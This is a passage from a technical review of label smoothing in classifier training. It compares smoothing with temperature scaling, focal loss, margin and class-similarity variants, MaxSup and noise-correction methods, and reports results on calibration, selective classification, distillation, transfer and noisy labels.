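They also tried histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of similar predictions on held-out data. It can correct different ranges of confidence by different amounts. It brought the two networks much closer on SVHN (0.68% for one-hot and 0.70% for smoothing) and on the articles (2.52% and 2.67%). On CIFAR-100, the one-hot network kept a clearer lead, at 1.27% against 2.01%.

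This comparison is limited because the ε with the lowest ECE before correction may not be the best one after it. Differences of a percentage point in ECE are also unreliable. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) found in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that the ranking of correction methods changed drastically with the choice of calibration measure.

Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, rely less on ECE. They tuned every training method by its loss on validation data and compared the ordinary cross-entropy on test data, which rewards both accuracy and calibration. A selection of their results:

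| Dataset and network | One-hot | Smoothing | One-hot, corrected | Smoothing, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.207 | 0.229 | 0.186 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.197 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.183 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.878 | 0.897 | 0.849 | 0.895 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.879 | 0.839 | 0.807 | 0.837 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.470 | 1.482 | 1.442 | 1.456 |
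| Covertype (tabular) | 0.252 | 0.277 | 0.248 | 0.259 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.813 | 0.641 | 0.731 | 0.636 |

Two more tabular datasets, Helena and Jannis, bring the total to nine settings. Smoothing had the lower loss in four of them before temperature scaling and in two (Helena and the newsgroup articles) after it. On CIFAR, the training methods' ECEs ranged from 2.2% to 6.3% before temperature scaling and from 0.5% to 1.1% after it.

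The newsgroup result may not contradict Wang, Feng and Zhang, who found smoothing worse on that data after correction. The two studies used different networks, and a model with a higher ECE can still have a lower loss if it is more accurate. The result is still the clearest case of smoothing improving a classifier in a way that adjusting the temperature could not.

### Confidence penalties and label correction

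There is much less evidence on how confidence penalties affect calibration. In Roschewitz and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, penalties gave no consistent advantage after recalibration.

Some indirect evidence comes from *focal loss*, which multiplies the cross-entropy on each example by (1−p_y)^γ, where p_y is the probability of the labelled class. This gives less weight to examples that the model already gets right. As Liu and colleagues explain, focal loss is an upper bound on H(q, p) − γH(p), the loss with a confidence penalty of strength γ. Minimising the bound and minimising the penalised loss both favour high entropy, though they are not equivalent.

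Focal loss reduced ECE on all four of Wang, Feng and Zhang's datasets, to between 1.0% and 3.8%. The fitted temperature was below 1 on three of them, so focal loss had made those networks underconfident. After temperature scaling, the one-hot networks had lower ECE on all four. Focal loss also lowered accuracy, from 72.9% to 59.2% on the newsgroup articles. Horowitz and Gal found that, after temperature scaling, focal loss gave a lower test loss than one-hot training in all four CIFAR image settings, though only barely in some, and a higher one on all three tabular datasets.

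Few studies have measured how label correction affects calibration. Müller and colleagues; Wang, Feng and Zhang; and Horowitz and Gal all leave it out. As the previous section showed, soft bootstrapping can make even an ideal model overconfident on correctly labelled data. It is still unknown how much of this overconfidence temperature scaling would remove.

The closest experiment used *inverse focal loss*, which Wang, Feng and Zhang designed to have the opposite effect to focal loss. It increased overconfidence, as intended, but in some cases the networks were better calibrated after post-training correction than those trained with plain cross-entropy. If overconfident training preserves useful differences between examples, label correction might have a similar benefit, but nobody seems to have tested this.

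### Three ways to limit the overshoot

Uniform smoothing gives every example of a class the same target. Several refinements are designed to lower confidence only where it is excessive, or to distribute the remaining probability more sensibly.

*Margin-based label smoothing*, by Liu and colleagues, leaves the logits alone until they are far apart. Its loss is

L = H(q, p) + λ Σₖ max(0, z_max − zₖ − m)

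where z_max is the largest logit and m is the permitted margin. Liu and colleagues fixed λ at 0.1 and tuned m on validation data. With m = 5, the logits (4, 2, 0) incur no penalty, while (10, 5, 0) incur one of 0.5, all of it from the third class. Uniform smoothing, by contrast, always pulls the logits together, however close they already are. Liu and colleagues argue that this constant pull towards an uninformative prediction can prevent the best compromise between accuracy and calibration.

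The margin also reduces the bias on uncertain labels, at least with two classes. At m = 2.94 the ceiling on confidence is 0.95, the same as for smoothing at ε = 0.1. A class with a true probability of 0.8 needs a logit gap of only 1.39, which is within the margin, so the best prediction remains 0.8, whereas smoothing lowers it to 0.77. With ten classes, most of this advantage disappears. If the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 for two classes and zero for the rest, the best prediction for the likelier class is 0.735 with m = 4.51 and 0.730 with smoothing, both with a ceiling of 0.91. The margin helps so little here because the penalty keeps the eight impossible classes within 4.51 of the top logit. Widening the margin to 6 raises the prediction to 0.784 but also raises the ceiling to 0.978.

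In Horowitz and Gal's experiments, margin-based smoothing had a lower test loss than uniform smoothing in all nine settings before temperature scaling and in eight after it. After temperature scaling, it had a lower loss than one-hot training in only three settings (Tiny-ImageNet, Helena and the newsgroup articles). Margin-based smoothing therefore avoids some of the harm that uniform smoothing does to test loss, but it does not reliably improve on one-hot training with a fitted temperature.

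*Class-similarity smoothing* keeps the amount of smoothing fixed and changes where the probability goes. Liu and JaJa (2020), in *Class-Similarity Based Label Smoothing for Confidence Calibration*, point out that a photograph of a dolphin is more likely to show a seal than a rose, although uniform smoothing gives both the same probability. They measure the distance d between every pair of classes and divide the ε among the other classes in proportion to exp(−βd), where β sets how strongly the closest classes are favoured. They tried distances between pixels, between an autoencoder's compressed versions of the images, and between vectors that represent the class names. The class names worked best. ECE at ε = 0.1 was:

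| Dataset and network | One-hot | Temperature scaling | Uniform smoothing | Smoothing by class names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 16.40% | 2.08% | 2.41% | 1.68% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 22.96% | 1.98% | 2.35% | 1.74% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 12.17% | 2.34% | 2.77% | 0.72% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, DenseNet | 13.98% | 3.45% | 3.77% | 1.19% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet | 24.95% | 4.83% | 5.24% | 1.23% |
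| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet | 22.39% | 10.15% | 12.92% | 4.21% |

Uniform smoothing is slightly worse than temperature scaling on all six networks, as it was in Müller and colleagues' experiments. Smoothing by class names does better than both. It caps confidence at about 0.90, practically the same as uniform smoothing, so the gain must come from how the remaining 10% is distributed. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since β is an extra setting with values from 0.5 to 6. These comparisons do not show whether the advantage would remain if every network had a fitted temperature.

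*Label relaxation* replaces the single smoothed target with the set of all distributions that give the labelled class at least 1−α. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, describe it as an optimistic choice because the loss uses whichever target in the set is closest to the prediction. For a prediction outside the set, the closest target puts 1−α on the label and divides α among the other classes in the proportions the model predicts. For the cat photograph, with p = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and α = 0.1, the target is (0.9, 0.073, 0.027) and the gradient is (−0.235, 0.172, 0.063). Like class-similarity smoothing, this keeps dog more probable than fox, but it needs no separate measure of similarity.

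*probly* includes smoothing and label relaxation, both at 0.1, but compares them on tasks that use uncertainty and not by their ECE. One is *active learning*, in which a program repeatedly chooses the examples that people should label next. Here it chose those with the smallest difference between the two most probable classes. The scores are the average accuracy over all rounds:

| Dataset | One-hot | Smoothing | Label relaxation | Temperature scaling |
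|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (tabular) | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.744 | 0.946 |
| RandomRBF (synthetic, tabular) | 0.890 | 0.893 | 0.885 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.815 | 0.819 | 0.814 | 0.800 |

Smoothing has a small advantage on all three. Label relaxation did badly on the letters, where its results also varied widely between runs (± 0.105). These scores depend on the retrained models' accuracy as well as their uncertainty, so they are weak evidence about calibration. But they show that the method with the best ECE need not be the most useful. Hanselle and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on image and preference data, where the best method depended on the task, the measure and the validation data.

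### Unfamiliar images and ambiguous labels

The best argument for changing the training loss is that a temperature fitted on one kind of data may be wrong for another, as Hekler and colleagues found with corrupted images. Label smoothing needs no held-out data, but its strength is also fixed in advance and doesn't adjust to how far accuracy falls on new data. A smoothed network that is underconfident by 0.05 on familiar images may look well calibrated when its accuracy drops by a few points, and overconfident after a larger drop.

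*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) illustrates how unpredictably training methods can affect calibration when test images differ from the training images. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.65% on ImageNet and 22.32% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes. MDCA, a training loss that matches average predicted probabilities to class frequencies, reduced the error on the drawings to 1.06%. With a vision transformer, the same loss reduced the error on the drawings only from 16.57% to 9.25%, and raised the error on ImageNet from 5.62% to 10.79%.

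A model may also meet images that belong to none of its classes, and ideally it should be less certain about them. *probly* measures this by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, smoothing made the score worse:

| Unfamiliar images | One-hot | Smoothing | Label relaxation | Temperature scaling |
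|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to CIFAR-10 | 0.872 | 0.767 | 0.806 | 0.874 |
| Very different | 0.912 | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.919 |

On ImageNet, smoothing made almost no difference (0.778 against 0.777 on similar images). The choice of loss may have had less effect there because the ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights and trained for only 20 epochs, while the CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch for 200.

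Neither smoothing nor temperature scaling can recover annotator disagreement that is missing from the labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) constructs an artificial dataset with three classes and a cluster of points that belong to one class with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. Every point in the cluster is given the majority label, as if annotators had voted. Temperature scaling and two other corrections reduced ECE when it was measured against the voted labels but increased it when it was measured against the true probabilities. Smoothing at ε = 0.1 would not help either, because it sets the same target of 0.933 for the labeled class whether or not a point is ambiguous.

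The effect also appears in real data. For nine combinations of model and dataset, Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, fitted temperatures on single labels and on the full distribution of human answers. Single labels gave worse probabilities every time, with Brier scores (the squared error between predicted and actual probabilities) 0.002 to 0.134 higher. If several people have labelled each example, fitting the temperature to all of their answers is better than smoothing their majority vote.

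### When smoothing adds to temperature scaling

If labelled held-out data resemble the data the model will be used on, smoothing is hard to justify for calibration alone. Temperature scaling needs few examples. Wang, Feng and Zhang obtained low ECEs with the smallest validation sets they tried, and the one-hot network kept its advantage at every size. Temperature scaling also uses measured errors to set the size of its adjustment, whereas smoothing requires retraining the network for each ε. *h-calibration* (2025) adds the theoretical objection that methods which raise entropy during training have no guarantee linked directly to a measure of miscalibration.

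Smoothing makes more sense when nobody can collect suitable held-out data, or when it improves the predictions themselves, as it did for translation and for Horowitz and Gal's newsgroup classifier. Even then, fitting a temperature afterwards and allowing it to fall below 1 is worthwhile. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* applied its own variant of temperature scaling to networks trained with several losses, including smoothing at ε = 0.05. The method consistently lowered their ECE, so the smoothed networks still had calibration error that could be reduced.

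A training method can help after temperature scaling only if it changes something other than the overall level of confidence. Horowitz and Gal's method, NeSCal, keeps one-hot labels and penalises differences between predictions for similar training images. If two similar images deserve the same confidence but get 0.9 and 0.6, this penalty can bring the two values together, which a single temperature cannot do. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, the test loss after temperature scaling was 0.794 with NeSCal, 0.849 with plain cross-entropy and 0.895 with label smoothing. NeSCal had the lowest loss after temperature scaling in seven of the eight image and tabular settings, so it is a better candidate than uniform smoothing for combining with a fitted temperature.

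## What information does label smoothing remove?

Label smoothing can bring a model's average confidence closer to its accuracy while making its confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. It also removes much of the information in the model's outputs about which other classes an image resembles. That information is useful for training a second model or reusing the first one on a new task.

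### Answering only when confident

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The first gives 50 answers at confidence 0.99, all correct, and 50 at 0.95, of which 30 are correct. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.18. The second gives every answer at confidence 0.8, so its ECE is zero. But the first model is more useful to someone who can pass half the questions to a human expert, because its 50 most confident answers are all correct. The second model's confidence is the same for every question, so it can't be used to choose which ones to pass on.

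*Selective classification* means answering only when confidence is above a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that the model answers, and *risk* is the error rate among those answers. Only the ranking of predictions by confidence matters, so a badly calibrated model can do this task perfectly. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes the ranking, so it cannot improve selective classification.

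Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a segmentation network, which classifies every pixel, on street scenes from Cityscapes. For each network, they varied only the strength of smoothing. They left out augmentations that blend images and their labels, since those also soften the targets.

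Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate on ImageNet when the networks classified every image. As more of the least confident predictions were left out, the one-hot networks soon had the lower error rate on the remaining images, and stronger smoothing widened the gap. When the error rate was limited to 1%, the smoothed networks could classify almost none of the images. In one street scene, both the smoothed and one-hot networks misclassified part of a pavement as road, but this error was among the most confident predictions only for the smoothed network.

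The damage was greater on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and kept the most confident 10% of each network's answers, about 9,090 images:

| Network | ε | Sketches among the answers | Error on photographs | Error on sketches | Error overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 1,148 | 1.2% | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 1,666 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 5.2% |
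| ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 2,362 | 3.8% | 27.4% | 10.0% |
| Vision transformer | 0 | 559 | 1.1% | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| Vision transformer | 0.1 | 859 | 1.9% | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| Vision transformer | 0.3 | 1,470 | 3.3% | 20.0% | 6.0% |

At the usual strength of ε = 0.1, smoothing nearly tripled the ResNet's confident errors and doubled the transformer's. Smaller experiments on CIFAR-100, tabular data and film reviews showed the same effect, though it was weaker on tabular data. The tabular and review experiments used a very strong ε of 0.6.

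### Why confident errors move up the ranking

Smoothing would not change how an ideal model ranks its predictions by confidence, because it turns a true top probability of η_max into (1−ε)η_max + ε/K, which increases with η_max. The harm to this ranking must therefore come from inputs that the model has not learned well.

Xia and colleagues trace it to the gradient. Smoothing changes the one-hot gradient on each logit by ε(qₖ − 1/K). Averaged over possible labels, the change for the model's top class is

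ε(η_top − 1/K)

where η_top is the true probability that the model's answer is right. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, this is 0.085 for an answer that is right 95% of the time, 0.04 for one that is right half the time and −0.01 for one that is always wrong. Gradient descent moves against these values. If two answers would otherwise have had the same confidence, smoothing holds back the one that is more likely to be right.

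Measurements on held-out images fit this explanation. Xia and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that had the same confidence. In the ResNet trained on one-hot targets, the largest logit was similar for both, but in the ResNet trained with label smoothing, it was larger for wrong answers. The smoothed network's logits therefore contain information about errors that its confidence lacks, though this does not prove that the gradient is the cause.

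*Logit normalisation*, a correction that Cattelan and Silva proposed in 2024, makes use of that information. It leaves the answers alone and ranks them by a new score instead of by confidence:

z_max / (Σₖ |zₖ|ʳ)^(1/r)

The logits are first shifted to have a mean of zero, and r is a power chosen on held-out data. With 1000 classes, two logits at 10 and 8 and the rest at 0, confidence is 0.847 and the score at r = 5 is 0.945. If the top two logits rise to 12 and 10, confidence increases to 0.876 but the score falls to 0.935. The score therefore penalises the large logits that accompany errors in smoothed networks.

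Logit normalisation brought the smoothed networks' selective classification close to that of the one-hot networks and had little effect on the one-hot networks. Some confident segmentation errors remained. The resulting score is not a probability, and choosing r requires labelled held-out data, as fitting a temperature does.

### Penalising the label or the top answer

Smoothing's effect on wrong answers is easier to see with the loss written in logits. Smoothing adds ε/K times the sum of the margins z_y − zₖ by which the labelled class's logit exceeds the others. That sum equals K(z_y − z̄), where z̄ is the mean logit, so

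L = H(q, p) + ε(z_y − z̄)

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, use this identity to criticise label smoothing. The added term lowers the labelled class's logit even when the model already prefers another class. They split the term into a sum over classes with smaller logits than the label, which restrains confidence, and a sum over classes with larger logits, which they call *error amplification*. Their alternative penalises the largest logit instead:

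L = H(q, p) + ε(z_max − z̄)

The two losses are identical when the model's answer is correct. Suppose instead that the logits for the cat photograph are (1, 3, 0), so the model answers "dog" with a confidence of 0.844. The gradients at ε = 0.1 are:

| Loss | Cat (the label) | Dog (the model's answer) | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | −0.886 | 0.844 | 0.042 |
| Label smoothing | −0.819 | 0.810 | 0.009 |
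| MaxSup | −0.919 | 0.910 | 0.009 |

All three losses raise the cat logit and lower the dog logit, so the name "error amplification" is misleading. Smoothing still corrects the mistake, but more slowly than one-hot training does, and MaxSup corrects it faster than either.

To test the two parts separately, Zhou and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet:

| Term added to cross-entropy | Accuracy |
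|---|---|
| None | 74.21% |
| Full label smoothing | 75.91% |
| Only the classes below the label | 75.98% |
| Only the classes above the label | 73.63% |
| MaxSup | 76.12% |

Error amplification is harmful on its own, but removing it from label smoothing raised accuracy by only 0.07 points. In a related experiment with the same network, accuracy varied by about 0.16 points between runs, so this ablation is weak evidence that error amplification matters much in practice. The gain from MaxSup as a whole is clearer. A ResNet-50 reached 76.4% with one-hot labels, 76.9% with smoothing and 77.7% with MaxSup, and accuracy varied by about 0.1 points. With a shorter training schedule, the figures were 76.4%, 76.7% and 77.1%.

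MaxSup pushes the top logit down by the same amount whether the answer is right or wrong, so it should also avoid the imbalance that Xia and colleagues describe. However, Zhou and colleagues report no results on selective classification. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, MaxSup had a slightly lower ECE than label smoothing (0.145 against 0.158) but a higher cross-entropy (1.77 against 1.48).

MaxSup also has a larger bias than label smoothing when labels are uncertain. Setting the expected gradient to zero shows that it lowers an ideal model's probability for the top class by ε(1 − 1/K), provided that class stays on top. With two classes, ε = 0.1 and a true probability of 0.8, the model predicts 0.75 under MaxSup and 0.77 under label smoothing.

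### Tight clusters and lost similarities

A network's last layer computes each class's logit by comparing the image's *features*, the previous layer's activations, with a vector of weights for that class. Müller and colleagues call this vector the class's template. If all templates have about the same length, a larger logit means the features are closer to that template. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class a high logit and all the other classes equal logits, so it moves the features towards the correct template and makes them equally distant from the others.

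One-hot training lets the probabilities of the wrong classes differ much more than label smoothing does. If a wrong class has a probability of 0.001, the one-hot gradient on its logit is 0.001. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the smoothed gradient is 0.001 − 0.01 = −0.009, which pushes the probability up towards 0.01. Smoothing also pushes wrong classes above 0.01 down. At the optimum of the smoothed loss, the model makes the same prediction for a fox that looks like a dog and a fox that looks like a cat.

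To show this, Müller and colleagues chose three classes and projected the features onto the plane through the classes' templates. With one-hot labels, the training images of each class formed a broad cluster. With smoothing, the clusters were tight and sat at the corners of a regular triangle. They plotted two breeds of poodle and a fish, the tench. The network trained on one-hot labels showed a continuous range between poodles and tench, which smoothing almost erased. In principle, one could use that range to measure how much a particular poodle resembled a tench.

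Smoothing hardly changed accuracy, which was 80.9% on ImageNet with or without it, and 86.7% against 86.8% on CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-100 plots, held-out images spread out from the tight training cluster towards the centre, so the network's confidence varied. This helps explain how a network that clusters its training images tightly can still be well calibrated.

The lost similarities matter in knowledge distillation, when a student learns from a smoothed teacher. On MNIST, a teacher trained with dropout had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead of dropout had a lower test error, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. The teachers differed in dropout as well as smoothing, so this comparison alone does not show that smoothing caused the student's higher error.

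In a second experiment, Müller and colleagues trained 56-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different smoothing strengths and distilled them into AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. The students learned only from the teacher's outputs. Smoothing improved the teacher up to ε = 0.6, but students of smoothed teachers did no better than an AlexNet trained directly on smoothed labels, and sometimes did worse. Students of teachers trained on one-hot labels beat that baseline at every temperature tested.

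### The dispute over distillation

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, reproduced the tight clusters but concluded that smoothing the teacher does not impair the student's accuracy. They point out that tightening the clusters of two similar classes also moves them apart, which makes the classes easier to distinguish. On their account, a smoothed teacher loses some detail about individual images but gives the student a clearer boundary between the classes most likely to be confused.

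Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, argue that the missing factor is temperature. Distillation often divides the teacher's logits by a temperature above 1 to increase the small probabilities. They found that with a smoothed teacher, higher temperatures made the student's features drift towards those of similar classes, which undoes the separation that Shen and colleagues value. They recommend using a low temperature with a smoothed teacher.

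Temperature cannot be the whole explanation, because Müller and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for the smoothed teachers in their CIFAR-10 experiment and still found no benefit. The choice of networks probably matters too. *Label Smoothing++* (Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li, 2025) reports distillation results for seven pairs of networks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. In six pairs, smoothing produced a student that was between 0.02 and 1.1 points more accurate than one-hot labels did. In the seventh, a ResNet-50 paired with the compact network ShuffleNet on CIFAR-100, smoothing lowered the student's accuracy by 0.8 points. The evidence therefore does not support a general rule against smoothed teachers, but a smoothed teacher's higher accuracy does not guarantee a better student.

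### Reusing features on new tasks

Networks trained for long enough on one-hot labels also form tight clusters. They tend towards *neural collapse*, in which the features of each class shrink to a single point and these points are equally far apart. Guo et al. (2025), in *Cross Entropy Versus Label Smoothing*, analyse a simplified model in which the features can take any value, instead of depending on an image and a network's weights. They derive the exact minimisers of both losses and show that smoothing makes the optimisation problem better conditioned, meaning the curvature of the loss differs less between directions, so in theory gradient descent converges faster. This fits Müller and colleagues' observation that their smoothed MNIST teacher trained much faster than the one with dropout.

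Collapsed features suit the classes in the training data but may lack details that other tasks need. Kornblith and colleagues reported in 2021 that smoothing tightened the clusters and made features transfer less well. Zhou and colleagues found the same with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They froze the network and trained only a new linear classifier on its features for each of six datasets. They also tested *online label smoothing*, which replaces the uniform distribution with the network's average prediction for each class.

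| New task | One-hot | Smoothing | Online smoothing | MaxSup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 90.1% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.4% | 71.3% | 73.1% | 73.9% |
| Bird species | 70.2% | 64.5% | 67.9% | 67.3% |
| Flowers | 91.0% | 84.8% | 87.5% | 88.8% |
| Food | 72.4% | 67.8% | 69.3% | 70.9% |
| Pets | 92.3% | 92.0% | 92.2% | 92.9% |

Label smoothing lowered accuracy on every new task, by up to six points, although it raised accuracy on ImageNet. MaxSup recovered about half to two thirds of the lost accuracy on the first five tasks and beat one-hot training on the sixth.

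Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss to reduced variation within classes. The average distance between features of the same class on validation images was 0.331 with one-hot labels, 0.254 with smoothing and 0.300 with MaxSup. But penalizing the size of all the logits preserved more variation than MaxSup (0.314) and led to worse transfer than smoothing in a separate CIFAR-10 test (72.4% against 74.6%). The amount of variation therefore doesn't predict transfer by itself, and what the variation encodes must also matter.

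The damage also seems to be reversible when the whole network can adapt. Zhou and colleagues pretrained a small vision transformer on ImageNet, then fine-tuned it to label the regions of a scene. On a standard measure of overlap with the correct regions, it scored 42.1% after one-hot pretraining, 42.4% after smoothing and 42.8% after MaxSup. Smoothing during pretraining is therefore riskier when the features will be used without fine-tuning.

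### Targets that keep class similarities

*Label Smoothing++* keeps 1−ε on the labelled class and learns how to divide the remaining ε among the others. For each class y, the target is

(1−ε)q + εC_y

where C_y is a distribution over the other K−1 classes and starts out uniform. Training C_y with ordinary cross-entropy would fail, because that loss is linear in the target and is lowest when C_y puts everything on one class. Chhabra and colleagues therefore use two losses. The network minimises H(target, p) with the target held constant, while C_y minimises H(p, target) with the prediction held constant.

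The second loss is lowest when C_y matches the network's average probabilities for the wrong classes, rescaled to sum to 1. If cat photographs get an average of 0.06 for "dog" and 0.02 for "fox", C_y moves towards 0.75 for "dog" and 0.25 for "fox". At ε = 0.1, the target for cat, dog and fox becomes (0.9, 0.075, 0.025). Like label correction, this mixes the model's own predictions into the label, but the target's confidence cannot rise above 1−ε. Online label smoothing has no such limit, and its targets become nearly one-hot as the network's predictions do. Chhabra and colleagues observed this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

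With Label Smoothing++, the clusters stayed compact, but the distances between them resembled those in the network trained on one-hot labels. The method assigned more probability to similar classes, such as "cat" for images of dogs. On six image datasets where Chhabra and colleagues ran their own baselines, it was 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than uniform smoothing. The gain was larger with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, from 78.8% to 81.1%, but that comparison appears to rely on baseline figures from earlier papers.

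However, every dog photograph still gets the same target. The method can restore the information that dogs generally resemble cats, but not how much a particular dog resembles one. Online label smoothing has the same limitation, and in the transfer results above it recovered only part of what uniform smoothing had lost.

Compact clusters are an advantage for some tasks, such as *open-set recognition*, where a classifier must reject images of classes that were absent from its training data. Compact clusters leave more of the feature space free for these unknown classes. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps the uniform distribution but chooses ε separately for each image. It applies more smoothing to images that clearly stand out from the strongest competing class than to images close to a competitor. In the losses it uses, less smoothing pulls an image more strongly towards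 its own class, so the method draws in the borderline images. It generally improved accuracy and the rejection of unknown classes, with gains of up to 4.7%.

Bahavan and colleagues smooth labels only while the network learns its features, and then train the final classifier on one-hot labels. Their result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the results from *probly*, where smoothing made a CIFAR-10 classifier worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

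### Does a confidence penalty lose the same information?

The gradient of a confidence penalty suggests that it should damage the ranking of answers less than label smoothing does. The penalty changes the gradient on each logit by βpᵢ(ln pᵢ + H), which depends on the prediction but not on the label. This change is therefore the same for two identical predictions, even if one is right and the other wrong, so the imbalance behind smoothing's poor selective classification does not arise in the same way.

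The confidence penalty's effect on class similarities is less clear. When the label is certain, the penalty's optimum also gives every wrong class the same probability, so a network that reached it would lose the same information as one trained with label smoothing. But the penalty pulls unlikely classes towards that optimum much more weakly than smoothing does. With ten classes, β = 0.24 gives about the same optimum as smoothing at ε = 0.1. If a wrong class has a probability of 0.001 and the prediction's entropy is about 0.50, the gradient on that class's logit is about −0.0005 under the penalty, compared with −0.009 under smoothing. Differences between wrong classes should therefore last longer under the penalty.

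These predictions come from the formulas, and the experiments in this section do not test them. Xia and colleagues did not include the confidence penalty. Zhou and colleagues tried it on ImageNet but measured only accuracy. With a ResNet-50 it reached 76.6%, between the results for one-hot training and label smoothing. They used β = 0.1, which with 1000 classes still allows a confidence of 0.968, while their smoothing strength rose from 0.1 to 0.2 during training. A fair test would match the two methods' confidence and then compare the models' risk at low coverage, the students distilled from them and their transfer to new tasks.

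## When labels are wrong, should training lower confidence or raise it?

Either lowering or raising confidence can help. Lowering it reduces what a network gains by memorising a wrong label, while raising it reinforces the patterns the network has already learned from correct labels. When many labels are wrong, methods that raise confidence often end up more accurate, but some fail unless the network first has a period of ordinary training. How well a method prevents memorisation seems to matter more than how confident it makes the network.

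### Patterns first, wrong labels later

Suppose a training set has ten classes and 40% of its labels are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other classes (symmetric noise). Of 100 similar cat photographs, about 60 are labelled "cat" and four or five have each of the other labels. An untrained network gives every class a probability of about 0.1, so the gradients on the cat logit add up to about 10 − 60 = −50, while those on each other logit add up to about +5.6. Any feature that the photographs share therefore becomes evidence for "cat". To fit a cat photograph labelled "truck", the network must use details specific to that image, which few other images' gradients reinforce. Networks therefore tend to learn general patterns first and memorise wrong labels later.

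A network that had learned only the shared features would give "cat" a probability of 0.6 on all 100 photographs, because 60% of the labels are "cat". It would be right every time with a confidence of only 0.6, so it would be very underconfident when judged by the true labels.

Wang and colleagues, who developed ProSelfLC, observed this underconfidence in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Before the network began to memorise wrong labels, its accuracy was well above its confidence, and the gap was wider with 40% wrong labels than with 20%. The gap was largest around step 21,000 of 39,000, soon after the first cut in the learning rate, when memorisation began. They plotted confidence as 1 − H(p)/ln K, which exaggerates the gap somewhat. With 100 classes, a prediction that gives one class a probability of 0.6 and divides the remaining 0.4 equally among the others scores only 0.45.

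Memorising the wrong labels then raised the network's confidence and lowered its accuracy. At the end of training with 40% wrong labels, average confidence on test images was 48.7% and accuracy was 47.6%. Accuracy had earlier reached 63.0%, so the signed gap between confidence and accuracy can be small even when a network has lost much of what it learned.

### Backward correction reverses label smoothing

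*Loss correction* uses an estimate of how often labels go wrong to undo the effect of the errors. If symmetric noise replaces a share α of the labels with a class drawn at random from all K, the average label changes from q to (1−α)q + αu. This is the same mixture that label smoothing produces on purpose. *Backward correction* reverses it by training on

(q − αu)/(1−α)

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, point out that label smoothing adds a uniform distribution to the label, while backward correction subtracts one. In this report's notation, backward correction is label smoothing with ε = −α/(1−α). With three classes and α = 0.2, ε is −0.25 and the label "cat" becomes (1.167, −0.083, −0.083). The corrected targets for many cat photographs with noisy labels average to (1, 0, 0).

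The targets are correct on average, but each one drives the model towards unlimited confidence. The gradient on the cat logit is p − 1.167, which is negative even at p = 1, so training keeps raising that logit. If the label is wrong and the network can memorise it, training raises the wrong class's logit without limit in the same way.

*Forward correction* avoids this problem by keeping the one-hot label and mixing the uniform distribution into the prediction:

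L = −ln((1−α)p_y + α/K)

This loss has an upper limit, and its gradient shrinks when the network is confident that the label is wrong. If the network gives the label a probability of 0.01, the gradient on that label's logit is −0.11 (again with three classes and α = 0.2), compared with −0.99 under ordinary cross-entropy.

### Smoothing still helps at 20% noise

On this reasoning, label smoothing should make noisy labels worse, because it adds more of the same noise. Lukasik and colleagues tested it by corrupting 20% of the training labels and measuring accuracy on correctly labelled test images. All the corrections in this table use a strength of 0.1:

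| Dataset and network | One-hot | Smoothing | Forward correction | Backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 80.8% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 57.1% | 60.7% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 54.9% | 59.0% | 60.0% | 52.3% |

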